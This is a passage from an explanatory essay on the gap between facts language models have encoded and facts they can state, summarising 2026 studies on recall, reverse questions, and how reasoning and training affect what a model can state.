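Researchers can also look for unstated knowledge without examining a model's internals. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the missing name when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two asking where Oasis first played and two asking who first played at the Boardwalk.

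The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11–12%. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can express only in the right context. These models are much larger and newer than the three in *Inside-Out*, so small models from 2024 are not the only ones that have trouble stating facts they have encoded. But Calderon and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so their study doesn't show how large the gap between internal and external scores would be in a newer model.

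Calderon and colleagues also found that recognising an answer could be easier than producing it. GPT-5 could answer questions in the original direction about 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but reverse questions about only 74%. When the models could choose from a list of options, reverse questions were no harder than the original ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. This suggests that some of the one-way marriages in GPT-4.1's list may also be failures of recall.

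Alexander could accept all this and say that researchers just need a better command. But if a model knew every sentence that some prompt could make it state, it would know that 1 + 1 = 3, because it could be told "Repeat after me: 1 + 1 = 3". Calderon and colleagues avoid this problem by using only text that doesn't contain the answer. To justify such restrictions, we have to distinguish prompts that reveal knowledge from prompts that supply it, and for that we need some idea of what the model knew before the prompt.

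Letting the model think first is closer to what Alexander had in mind, since his machine has unlimited time. For *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, taking up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning brought out right answers that the models practically never gave without it, even to simple questions that required no deduction. It helped in two ways:

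- **More computation:** The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.
- **Related facts:** Without reasoning, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal. It could when it first listed the other nine.

More thinking did not always help. On the same set of questions, results improved until the meaningless text reached about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then got worse. Reasoning also introduced errors. The final answer was right in 41.4% of cases when every fact the model recalled while reasoning was correct, but in only 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arose because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. So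 giving a real model more time would not necessarily bring its list closer to that of Alexander's idealised machine.

Training can also change how much a model recalls. Ma and Hewitt report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can teach them to do better. Suppose that after such training a model lists a fact it had always left out, even though its hidden states had already ranked that fact first. The model has learned the fact according to Definition 1, but according to the internal score in *Inside-Out* it already knew the fact and has learned to state it.
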